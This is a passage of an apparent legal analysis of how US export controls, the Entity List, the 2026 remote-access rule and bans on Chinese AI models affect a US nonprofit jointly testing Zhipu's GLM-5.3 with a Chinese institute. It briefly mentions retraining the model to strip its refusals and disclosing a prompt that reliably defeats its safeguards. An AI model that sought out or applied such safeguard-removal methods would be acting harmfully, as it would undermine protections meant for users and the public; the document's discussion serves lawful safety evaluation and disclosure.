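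BIS exempts anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do, for example by taking it apart. The exemption does not cover running GLM-5.3 on an Ascend chip to test the model. An institute that is short of American chips may well use Huawei's, so the nonprofit should be wary of logging in to the institute's machines or paying their running costs. The two sides can avoid most of the problem by each running the tests on their own computers and comparing results.

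### The May 2025 guidance on training Chinese models

The policy statement that warns against self-blinding is mainly about the chips that developers use to train AI models. BIS issued it on 13 May 2025 and listed three activities that may need a licence:

- exporting advanced chips to a data-centre company that will use them to train models for organisations headquartered in China
- transferring chips that such a company already has, for the same purpose
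- support or services by a US person that may assist such training

The list also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. For all three activities, the person must have knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This condition appears only once, above the list, and is easy to miss. WilmerHale states it when describing the guidance but omits it from its closing forecast, which mentions only services that assist the training of Chinese models. Without the condition, the guidance would require any American who advised a Chinese laboratory on training to get a licence, which goes further than BIS's wording.

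The statement is also not a regulation. According to Crowell & Moring, it applies the existing prohibitions on support by US persons and on military-intelligence users. WilmerHale argues that it still has legal effect, because it gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. This argument seems right for a supplier that ignores clear warning signs, but less convincing for a nonprofit working with a civilian institute. BIS found only that access to chips for training has the "potential" to enable military-intelligence and weapons uses, which falls short of a high probability in a particular case. BIS also warned that it may put foreign organisations on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even without a violation.

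Testing mostly falls outside the statement. BIS defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimisation algorithms to evaluate its output and improve its performance, and an ordinary test leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals is closer to the definition and would probably meet it if the dataset were large enough. Even then, the nonprofit would need a licence only if it knew of a forbidden use.

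Some lawyers have described the guidance more broadly than the policy statement itself, which covers only training. A&O Shearman mentions an alert about using American chips for "training and inference" of Chinese models, where inference means running a finished model. The difference is small in practice, because section 744.6 already forbids any service that knowingly helps Chinese military intelligence, including running a finished model for it.

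### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS said that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. It also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

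The nonprofit could rely on this second position to protect its scoring program by running it on its own server. The institute would submit GLM-5.3's answers and receive scores without getting the code. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if the sender knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to an organisation headquartered in China. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies count too, wherever they are. BIS reviews applications case by case. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it covers the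 same technology.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at a "total processing performance" of 12,000,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 H200s would reach the threshold. A server with eight H200s, enough to run many large open-weight models, reaches about 1% of the threshold.

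The institute's own use of a server or two is therefore far below the threshold, but the threshold appears to apply to the total that a data centre supplies to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster adds that the total can include several data centres linked to work as one system, and suggests that operators consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest. If the nonprofit rents a server from a foreign provider and gives the institute a login, the institute's share could count towards a total that is already close to the threshold. BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, so a provider might ask who will use the server, and might refuse the institute just to avoid the paperwork.

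The location of the computers probably matters more to the nonprofit than their number. BIS describes the control as applying to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement arises only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. Under BIS's definitions, an export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of use or user within a foreign country. If an American company sells the nonprofit a server and it stays in Boston, none of these takes place. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gives the aim as preventing evasion through data centres in "third countries". Lending the institute time on a Boston server therefore appears to remain lawful, as long as the login does not reveal controlled technology and the nonprofit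 knows of no forbidden use.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the rule came out that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His description is fair for large foreign data centres but too broad for small loans of computing power inside the United States.

The rule can apply to chips already abroad if their use changes. An overseas data centre that begins to supply Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if the original sale of the chips was lawful. Data centres that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster says BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements,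 so operators cannot be sure BIS will accept that the 2009 opinion fully covers their past conduct.

The same rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The partners might therefore need a licence to put their own servers in Singapore as neutral ground. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, but a nonprofit would want BIS to confirm that the exemption covers it.

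Sending advanced chips to the institute itself would require a licence. According to Bessent, the H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. A January 2026 BIS rule, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers in China to screen their users to keep out unauthorised parties. Even a Chinese cloud company with licensed chips may therefore have to turn some institutes away.

### Does the rule cover testing as well as training?

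The remote-access rule covers testing in principle. BIS describes the aim in one passage as making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, but in another it refers to "training or running" them. The licence requirement depends on how much computing power the data centre supplies and to whom. A foreign data centre that supplies 1,000 H200s to Chinese customers exceeds the threshold whether they are training or testing a model.

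BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it considers that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption does not cover safety tests, even harmless ones. Evaluators can request a similar exemption while the comment period is open.

Few joint tests would need an exemption. Running GLM-5.3 through several thousand questions takes only a few servers. A test in which thousands of copies of the model work on long tasks at once might need hundreds of chips, as might a large retraining programme. Even a project of that size would fall outside the rule if the partners used computers in the United States, but the limits on controlled technology and on support for military intelligence would still apply.

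### Personal data in test materials

The Justice Department's data-security rule, in force since April 2025, restricts commercial dealings that give Chinese parties access to large sets of sensitive personal data about Americans. These include health or financial records on more than 10,000 people and genomic data on more than 100, even with names removed. Invented questions, model weights and scores contain no such data, but a medical test built from real patient records might, as might prompts taken from Americans' private chats. The rule bans selling or licensing such data to the institute but allows some employment and service contracts under security conditions. An unpaid exchange may fall outside the rule, though a nonprofit with real patient records would need legal advice before relying on that.

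## Blacklisted organisations: Zhipu, the Entity List and the military-company list

The nonprofit can normally send its unpublished scoring program to a Chinese university without a licence. It would need a licence to send the same program to Zhipu, because Zhipu is on the Entity List, and BIS would probably refuse. The listing does not stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3, reading Zhipu's papers or talking to its staff. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which now includes Alibaba and Baidu. That list does not affect exports and matters mainly to organisations that do business with the Defense Department.

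### How an organisation gets on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. According to BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the committee adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry.

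The committee must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is well short of proof of wrongdoing. BIS usually publishes a sentence or two of reasons but not the underlying facts. The 2018 export control statute lets BIS skip advance notice and public comment, so a listing can take effect the day it is published. The organisation can ask for removal afterwards, and BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare.

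BIS sometimes removes organisations from the list. In the rule that listed Zhipu, it also removed three Indian nuclear organisations to make it easier for the US and India to cooperate on energy. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". Whether an organisation is listed can depend on relations between governments as well as on its own conduct.

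### What a listing restricts

Each entry on the Entity List sets its own licence requirement and policy for reviewing applications. For Zhipu and the other listed organisations in this section, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 software and technology that most Chinese organisations can receive without a licence. Licence exceptions are unavailable unless the entry allows them.

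The requirement applies when the listed organisation is a party to the transaction, whether as buyer, intermediary, recipient or final user. Sending a program to an unlisted university doesn't avoid the requirement if the nonprofit knows the university will pass it to Zhipu.

Many entries, including Zhipu's, have a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Zhipu's entry gives safety research no special treatment. BIS estimates that the application form takes about half an hour, but a nonprofit would find it harder to explain why a company that BIS has linked to China's military should receive unpublished American software.

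Some entries also carry a "footnote 4" designation, which BIS gave to the Chinese chip designer Biren and its affiliates. BIS's *Entity List Additions* explains that the licence requirement for such companies also covers certain items made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. Footnote 4 matters most to foreign chipmakers and server suppliers. It would change little for an American nonprofit, whose own unpublished software is subject to the EAR anyway.

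The Entity List restricts what people send to an organisation, but they can still receive what it publishes. Unlike some Treasury sanctions, it does not freeze assets or forbid payments. An American can buy a subscription from a listed company, as long as nothing they send in return is subject to the EAR. The same condition applies to conversation. An engineer can discuss safety policy, published results or the general difficulty of testing models with someone from Zhipu, but explaining an unpublished testing method could be an export of technology.

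### Zhipu's listing

On 21 May 2024, eight months before BIS listed it, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, alongside 15 other companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The signatories voluntarily promised to test advanced models for severe risks and to set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article on the listing, Zhipu was the first Chinese AI company to sign publicly.

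On 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS said that all ten "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It gave no other reason and did not name a military customer, contract or weapon. Members of Congress have since made more specific claims about Zhipu's military links.

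Zhipu replied on the night of 15 January, before the listing took effect. It strongly opposed the decision, which it said "lacks factual basis". It described its origins at Tsinghua University and its record of releasing models since 2022, and argued that the listing would not materially affect its business because it had its own core technology. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI work while "adhering to the highest safety standards".

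Public evidence does not show who is right about the military link. Zhipu's prediction about its business is easier to judge, at least on the technical side. The company has continued to release models, and GLM-5.3 ranked among the best open models. CAISI has also tested a Zhipu model since the listing.

Zhipu's entries in the Federal Register notice require a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. They do not carry the footnote 4 designation that the newsletter Geopolitechs reported, which would have extended the controls to more foreign-made products. BIS had already listed SenseTime and iFlytek, which now also make language models, in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, although the newsletter called Zhipu the first Chinese language-model company on the list.

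Someone checking a partner's name against the notice could miss a match. The notice lists the main company as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as its other names, but it does not include the name Z.ai. Three of the related companies in the notice, Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology and Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology, do not have "Zhipu" in their names. A listing covers the company whatever brand it trades under, so the nonprofit needs the legal name of whoever will receive its software.

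### The Beijing academy and other Chinese evaluators

The Trump administration continued to add AI organisations to the Entity List. On 25 March 2025 BIS announced 80 additions from several countries, 12 of which concerned AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's military industry, according to BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). One of the 12 was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped launch CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network, the month before.

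In a notice of 28 March 2025, BIS accused the academy and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring and trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. BIS also said they had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". This charge is more specific than the one against Zhipu, though BIS again published no evidence. Sending the academy anything subject to the EAR requires a licence.

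The academy's listing does not cover CnAISDA's other members. An American can attend a CnAISDA meeting and give a talk based on published work, even if the academy's staff are in the audience. But if the nonprofit emails an unpublished scoring program to a working group that includes someone from the academy, it exports the program to a listed organisation. It could avoid this by publishing the program first or by sending it only to unlisted members.

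The nonprofit has to check each of the other members separately. CnAISDA includes one institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BIS has listed some of the others, such as the Institute of Computing Technology. BIS has also listed whole universities with defence links, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, so the same licence requirement would apply to a department there that publishes AI benchmarks as to one that designs aircraft. Because BIS can change the list without notice, a check made when the partners sign their agreement may be out of date by the time they exchange files.

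### DeepSeek's unpublished listing and Alibaba's Singapore unit

In 2025 the committee approved listing DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of June 2026 the administration had not published the listings, because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

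The committee's vote has no legal effect on exporters until BIS publishes an entry. Based on the position reported in June, the nonprofit could therefore send DeepSeek an EAR99 program without a licence if it knew of no forbidden use. But a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, and the rules on military intelligence apply whether or not a company is on the Entity List. A nonprofit that knew of this statement would need to ask DeepSeek what the program is for, and a lawyer might well advise it to send only published material.

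In November 2026 BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers. Most of the others belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. BIS filed the rule on 23 November for publication two days later. It requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

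BIS based these listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not say that a diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. According to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026), Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion and said it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend its rights. Alibaba's denial does not quite contradict BIS's stated ground, since a company can pose a risk of diverting chips without having diverted any.

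The rule that blacklists Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, does not cover the parent company or the team in China that makes Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

### Companies that a listed organisation owns

For six weeks in late 2025, the licence requirements for listed organisations also applied to any company they owned at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. BIS published this "Affiliates Rule", often called the 50% rule, on 30 September 2025. Stakes held by different listed organisations were added together, so a testing company owned 30% by Zhipu and 20% by the Beijing academy would have faced the same licence requirements as its owners.

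Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS generally treated a subsidiary as a separate organisation, which is why the Zhipu notice names ten companies. Exporters could largely rely on searching the list. Under the rule, exporters also had to find out who owned their partners, and ownership records for private Chinese companies can be hard to get.

The US suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. China likewise extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the latest round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the American extension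 as part of the truce.

As of December 2026, Zhipu's licence requirement does not automatically apply to a company that Zhipu owns but BIS has not named. Zhipu's ownership is still a warning sign, because the nonprofit would need a licence if it knew that the company would pass the software to Zhipu. The full rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again, so the partners in a test that runs into the new year would be wise to check ownership now.

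The rule would make little difference to an institute that is part of a public university, since no listed company owns it. It could matter if the institute works through a spin-off company with outside investors. The rule also extends a listing only from an owner to its subsidiaries, so even in full force it would not apply Apex's listing to Alibaba.

### How Huawei's listing disrupted technical standards

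American companies have already faced a version of the evaluators' problem. Engineers from rival firms meet in international bodies to write technical standards, such as the 5G standards that let any phone work with any network. To agree on a standard, they have to explain their technology to each other. After BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, an American engineer who shared unpublished technical details with Huawei's engineers at such a meeting could be exporting to a listed company.

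BIS responded within a week with a temporary licence for 5G standards work. In June 2020 it replaced this with a lasting permission to release certain technology to Huawei and its affiliates in standards organisations. But other organisations on the Entity List took part in the same bodies, and participants often did not know who employed whom. According to BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), American companies then stopped sharing information even in legitimate standards work, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

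BIS widened the permission in September 2022, but only for organisations listed under the general provision of the Entity List rules. By its own later count, it had by then added more than 400 organisations under other provisions. One organisation told BIS that its legal department would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend. Others complained that they had to keep checking the membership of every standards body against several government lists.

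In July 2024 BIS removed most standards work from the scope of the EAR. It concluded that the danger to national security from losing American participation "far outweighs the risks" of releasing low-level technology to listed organisations. The change took five years, even though American industry and the government both wanted American firms to take part in standards work.

The law had never banned the meetings, but companies could not tell which remarks needed a licence, so they took the safest option and stayed away. Evaluators face the same uncertainty and have less money for lawyers.

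### Does AI evaluation count as standards work?

The exception applies to some joint evaluation projects, but probably not to an ordinary test of one model. Section 734.10 of the EAR defines a standard as a document that provides, "for common and repeated use", rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes. Standards work includes developing, interpreting and applying such a document, and checking whether a product meets the standard (conformity assessment).

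Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, a guide for open-source developers, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The release of software or technology is for a standards-related activity.
- The material is EAR99 or falls under one of a few permitted entries on the control list.
- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

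Suppose the nonprofit and the institute want to write a public protocol for measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The protocol would set the number of attempts, the model's settings and the scoring method, so that any laboratory could follow it. Such a protocol appears to meet the EAR's definition of a standard. If so, the nonprofit could share its EAR99 scoring program to develop the protocol, and the EAR would not apply to that release. The nonprofit could share the program even with Zhipu or the Beijing academy, because the exception applies regardless of recipient.

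The partners would not need to work through an official standards organisation, because BIS removed that requirement in 2022. It later confirmed that outsiders can apply a published standard under the exception. The work can also continue after publication, and testing GLM-5.3 against an existing protocol could count as conformity assessment.

The exception may allow evaluators to keep some questions secret. BIS's text requires publication of the standard, but not of everything participants exchange while developing or applying it. One commenter described events where competing companies confidentially test unreleased products against each other to make sure they work together. BIS agreed with most of the comments on that topic, though it did not mention these events in its final definition. Using secret questions to check a model against a public protocol seems similar, but BIS has not addressed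 it.

A project that only tests whether GLM-5.3 can find security flaws is less likely to qualify, because it produces a finding about one model rather than a rule for common use. Calling the paper a "standard" would not change that. Commenters asked BIS to cover general exchanges about emerging issues, but the definition does not mention them. Even if the project qualified, an automated attack system or unpublished know-how about a pathogen generally would not, because such material is usually controlled for more than anti-terrorism reasons.

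BIS wrote the exception with products such as phones and aircraft in mind and has not said how it applies to AI evaluation. A nonprofit would be sensible to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before relying on the exception to work with a listed partner.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The 1260H list is named after the section of the annual defence law for fiscal year 2021 in which Congress told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify if China's armed forces own it or have ties to it, or if it contributes to the defence industry through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, both of which develop AI models.

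Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department may not sign or renew contracts with companies on the 1260H list. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy their goods and services through other suppliers, except for components. The list does not require export licences or forbid private Americans to deal with the companies, but banks, investors and university lawyers may still treat a listing as a warning.

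The two lists can have seemingly odd results for the same corporate group. The nonprofit can normally send its scoring program to Alibaba's AI researchers in China, even though the Pentagon calls Alibaba a military company, but it would need a licence to send the program to Apex in Singapore.

| Organisation | US status | Licence needed to send it an unpublished EAR99 program? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
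| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List, March 2025 | Yes |
| Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit | Entity List, November 2026 | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| DeepSeek | Approved for the Entity List but unpublished as of June 2026 | Normally no |
| Alibaba and Baidu | 1260H list, June 2026 | Normally no |

The 1260H list imposes almost no obligations on a nonprofit that does no business with the Defense Department. A nonprofit that sells testing services to the department would need to check whether it relies on a listed company, as it might if it ran its tests on Alibaba's paid cloud. A university institute is unlikely to be listed, because the law is aimed at businesses.

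### Zhipu as the maker of the model

In the running example, the partners send nothing to Zhipu, so the company's listing does not restrict the project. Whether they can legally send things to each other depends on the institute's own status and on what they send.

This could change if the institute has close ties to Zhipu. The company came out of Tsinghua, and a researcher there may have a second job at Zhipu or plan to use the nonprofit's scoring program in a project with the company. If the nonprofit knows of such a link, it should treat Zhipu as a user of the program and get a licence before sending the program to the institute. A written promise from the institute not to pass on unpublished material would help, but the nonprofit could not rely on it if other facts suggested that the institute would share the material anyway.

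Reporting a problem to Zhipu is also harder than reporting one to an unlisted company. If the partners find a prompt that reliably defeats GLM-5.3's safeguards, good practice is to tell Zhipu privately and give it time to respond before publishing. A short description of the problem is probably not "technology" under the EAR. A detailed account of why the safeguards fail and how to retrain the model might be, because it is information for developing the next version. Sending Zhipu even EAR99 technology requires a licence.

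The fundamental research exclusion probably solves this if the partners intend to publish the account and are free to do so. It does not help with a flaw they consider too dangerous ever to publish, which is the kind a developer most needs to hear about. In that case, the nonprofit might have to limit itself to a bare warning to Zhipu while the nonprofit applies for a licence.

Zhipu has not yet released the weights of GLM-5.4, so evaluators would have to test it on Zhipu's servers, and the company would receive whatever they type. The Entity List does not prohibit paying for the account. Ordinary questions are not technology, so the nonprofit could send thousands of them. But many tests of programming or hacking ability include code in the prompt. If the code is the nonprofit's own and unpublished, sending it to Zhipu is an export of software to a listed company. The nonprofit could use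 public code instead, or wait for Zhipu to release the weights.

### Zhipu as the partner

If Zhipu itself joined the test, the two sides could still run public benchmarks on their own machines, compare scores and write a paper. They could discuss published methods on a call and exchange drafts they intend to publish. The American side's new results would be outside the EAR if the project qualified as fundamental research.

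The nonprofit could not send Zhipu the unpublished scoring program it had written before the project, and its engineers could not explain unpublished methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The simplest remedy is to publish both, which would make them available to anyone, including Zhipu. Publishing secret test questions would defeat their purpose, but many such questions are outside the EAR.

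The nonprofit might also keep the scoring program on its own US server and let Zhipu submit answers for marking. Relying on BIS's older cloud guidance for this is riskier with a listed company than with a university, because a mistake that exposed the code would be an unlicensed export to Zhipu. Showing unpublished code to a visitor from Zhipu carries the same risk.

BIS listed Zhipu for advancing "military modernization", which also puts the nonprofit on notice that its help could reach military intelligence. Before teaching Zhipu's engineers to measure hacking ability, for instance, the nonprofit would need to ask who will use the results, and it could not safely go ahead if the users appeared to include an intelligence unit of the armed forces. The finding does not make Zhipu itself a military-intelligence organisation, so Americans are not automatically barred from helping it with a test.

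## Government bans on Chinese AI models and the exceptions for testing

Unlike export controls and the Entity List, which apply to every American organisation, bans on Chinese AI models apply only to government bodies and some of the people they pay. They do not apply to the nonprofit in the running example as long as its money is private. Most of the bans name DeepSeek and not Zhipu, and the federal ones include exceptions for testing. The government itself tests Chinese models and publishes the scores, but it does not do this testing with Chinese institutions. For a laboratory or university that wants to work with a Chinese institution, the terms of its federal grants may be more restrictive than any ban on a model.

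### DeepSeek on official devices

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app soon became the most downloaded in Apple's US App Store. Government offices began to ban it within days. The Navy told its personnel not to use it for any purpose, and NASA blocked it on agency devices and networks. In March, bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff not to open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government equipment. Each office made its own decision, and no federal law required these restrictions.

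Texas was the first state to act, on 31 January 2025. New York and Virginia followed in February, and other states later. These bans can affect evaluators because a public university is usually a state body. An earlier Texas ban, on the video app TikTok, stopped professors at public universities from using the app on university devices and networks, even to study it. A group of researchers sued, and a federal judge upheld the ban in December 2023, partly because the professors could still use TikTok on their own devices and connections. Personal devices are little help for testing a large AI model, which needs the university's servers. A researcher at a state university should therefore read the state's list before downloading anything, and check whether it names Zhipu as well as DeepSeek.

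In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Their bill would have the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, order federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's app and any later app or service developed by High Flyer. They modelled it on the 2022 law that took TikTok off federal devices, and both make exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers. Congress instead wrote a ban for defence and intelligence agencies into the annual defence law.

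### The 2026 defence law

The National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy each year. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025. Section 1532 contains its ban on DeepSeek, and the text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI that DeepSeek or High Flyer develops, including successors to current models. It also includes AI from organisations that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High Flyer has a stake of at least 20%.

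For other Chinese developers, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to remove AI made by a "covered artificial intelligence company" that he finds to be a national security risk. Zhipu meets that definition because it is based in China and also because it is on the Entity List, which is part of the government's Consolidated Screening List. But section 1532 does not bar Zhipu's GLM-5.3 from Pentagon computers unless the Secretary issues guidance that covers the company.

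The statute defines covered AI and covered companies separately, a distinction that several summaries miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran generally. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, treats the definition of a covered company as part of the definition of covered AI. A contractor who follows the broader reading will not break the law, but may turn down a test that is legal.

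Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. A nonprofit that tests American models for the Pentagon could therefore test DeepSeek's models in a separate, privately funded project. Research grants are not contracts under the law, so this clause probably doesn't cover a university with only a Pentagon grant, although the grant may have similar terms. Freshfields expects the department to make contractors certify that they comply. A contractor that certifies falsely could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

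The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientifically valid research, or for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". He can also waive it for operations such as counterterrorism and for critical functions, and must take steps to reduce the risks of any use he permits. A contractor testing a DeepSeek model for the Pentagon therefore needs a waiver, but one testing Zhipu's GLM-5.3 does not, even though Zhipu is on the Entity List and its model is better at hacking than DeepSeek's.

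Two other provisions of the same act affect fewer evaluators. Section 6604 directs intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. The other bars engineers based in China from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems, Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. They had found that Microsoft used such engineers for nearly a decade. An evaluator that runs tests on a Pentagon cloud could not ask a partner in Beijing to maintain the system.

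### The 2027 defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was still in draft in mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported that the parties agreed about competing with China despite disagreeing about much of the bill.

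*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the drafts include provisions on how the Pentagon buys AI and on the AI capabilities of adversaries. The Senate version also contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write the current limits on exporting the most advanced AI chips into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That would make the limits harder for a president to relax, but it would not ban testing a model. The procurement provisions matter more to evaluators, because Congress could use them to turn the 2026 act's instruction to "consider" guidance on other Chinese companies into an order. None of the draft provisions binds anyone until both chambers agree on a text and it becomes law.

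### The No Adversarial AI Act, clause by clause

A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would cover Chinese AI in every federal agency. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters and members of the House Select Committee on China announced it on 25 June 2025, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

The U.S. House bill *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that deals with risks in government purchasing, 60 days to list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The Office of Management and Budget would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. An owner could have a model removed by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had made it, if the council agreed.

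The clause on the list is loosely drafted. It uses only the term "foreign adversary", which the bill defines elsewhere as a country (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran). The bill has a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", for companies that have their headquarters in one of those countries or are at least 20% owned by people or companies from there. The sponsors obviously meant to include companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, but those companies could argue that the clause doesn't cover them.

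Akin describes the bill as seeking to prohibit agencies from using such AI, but its operative words would only require the head of each agency to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" AI from companies on the list within 90 days. At a minimum, agencies would have to consider using their existing power to exclude risky suppliers from purchases. An agency head could apparently consider a model and keep it. Agencies would also have to finish this review up to three months before OMB had to publish the list.

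**The exceptions.** An agency head could approve the use of a listed model if it was necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or analysis
- counterterrorism or counterintelligence
- avoiding harm to mission-critical functions

The testing exception is broader than the waiver in section 1532 because the testing need not be for national security. For example, an agency could use the exception to compare how well Chinese and American models translate tax forms.

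The agency head would have to notify OMB, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's oversight committee in writing of any exception, but none of them could refuse it. For a test by CAISI, the Commerce Secretary would presumably have to send the notice. This would be little trouble for a routine test, but officials might be more reluctant to approve a test if they expected members of Congress to ask about it.

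The bill does not mention contractors, grant holders or private organisations, so it would not stop the nonprofit from testing GLM-5.3 or working with the institute.

Congress has not passed the No Adversarial AI Act. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* page lists the House version, H.R. 4142, as in the oversight committee, and LegiPlex's *No Adversarial AI Act* page lists the Senate companion as S. 2177. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in August 2025 contained much the same list and exceptions as the bill, apparently in an attempt to attach them to the 2026 defence bill. The defence law that passed has section 1532 instead. If the No Adversarial AI Act does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

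### An app that sends data to China and weights that do not

Questions that officials type into DeepSeek's app go to the company's servers, and DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. Chinese law can compel companies there to help the state's intelligence services. The first device bans were mainly a response to this risk.

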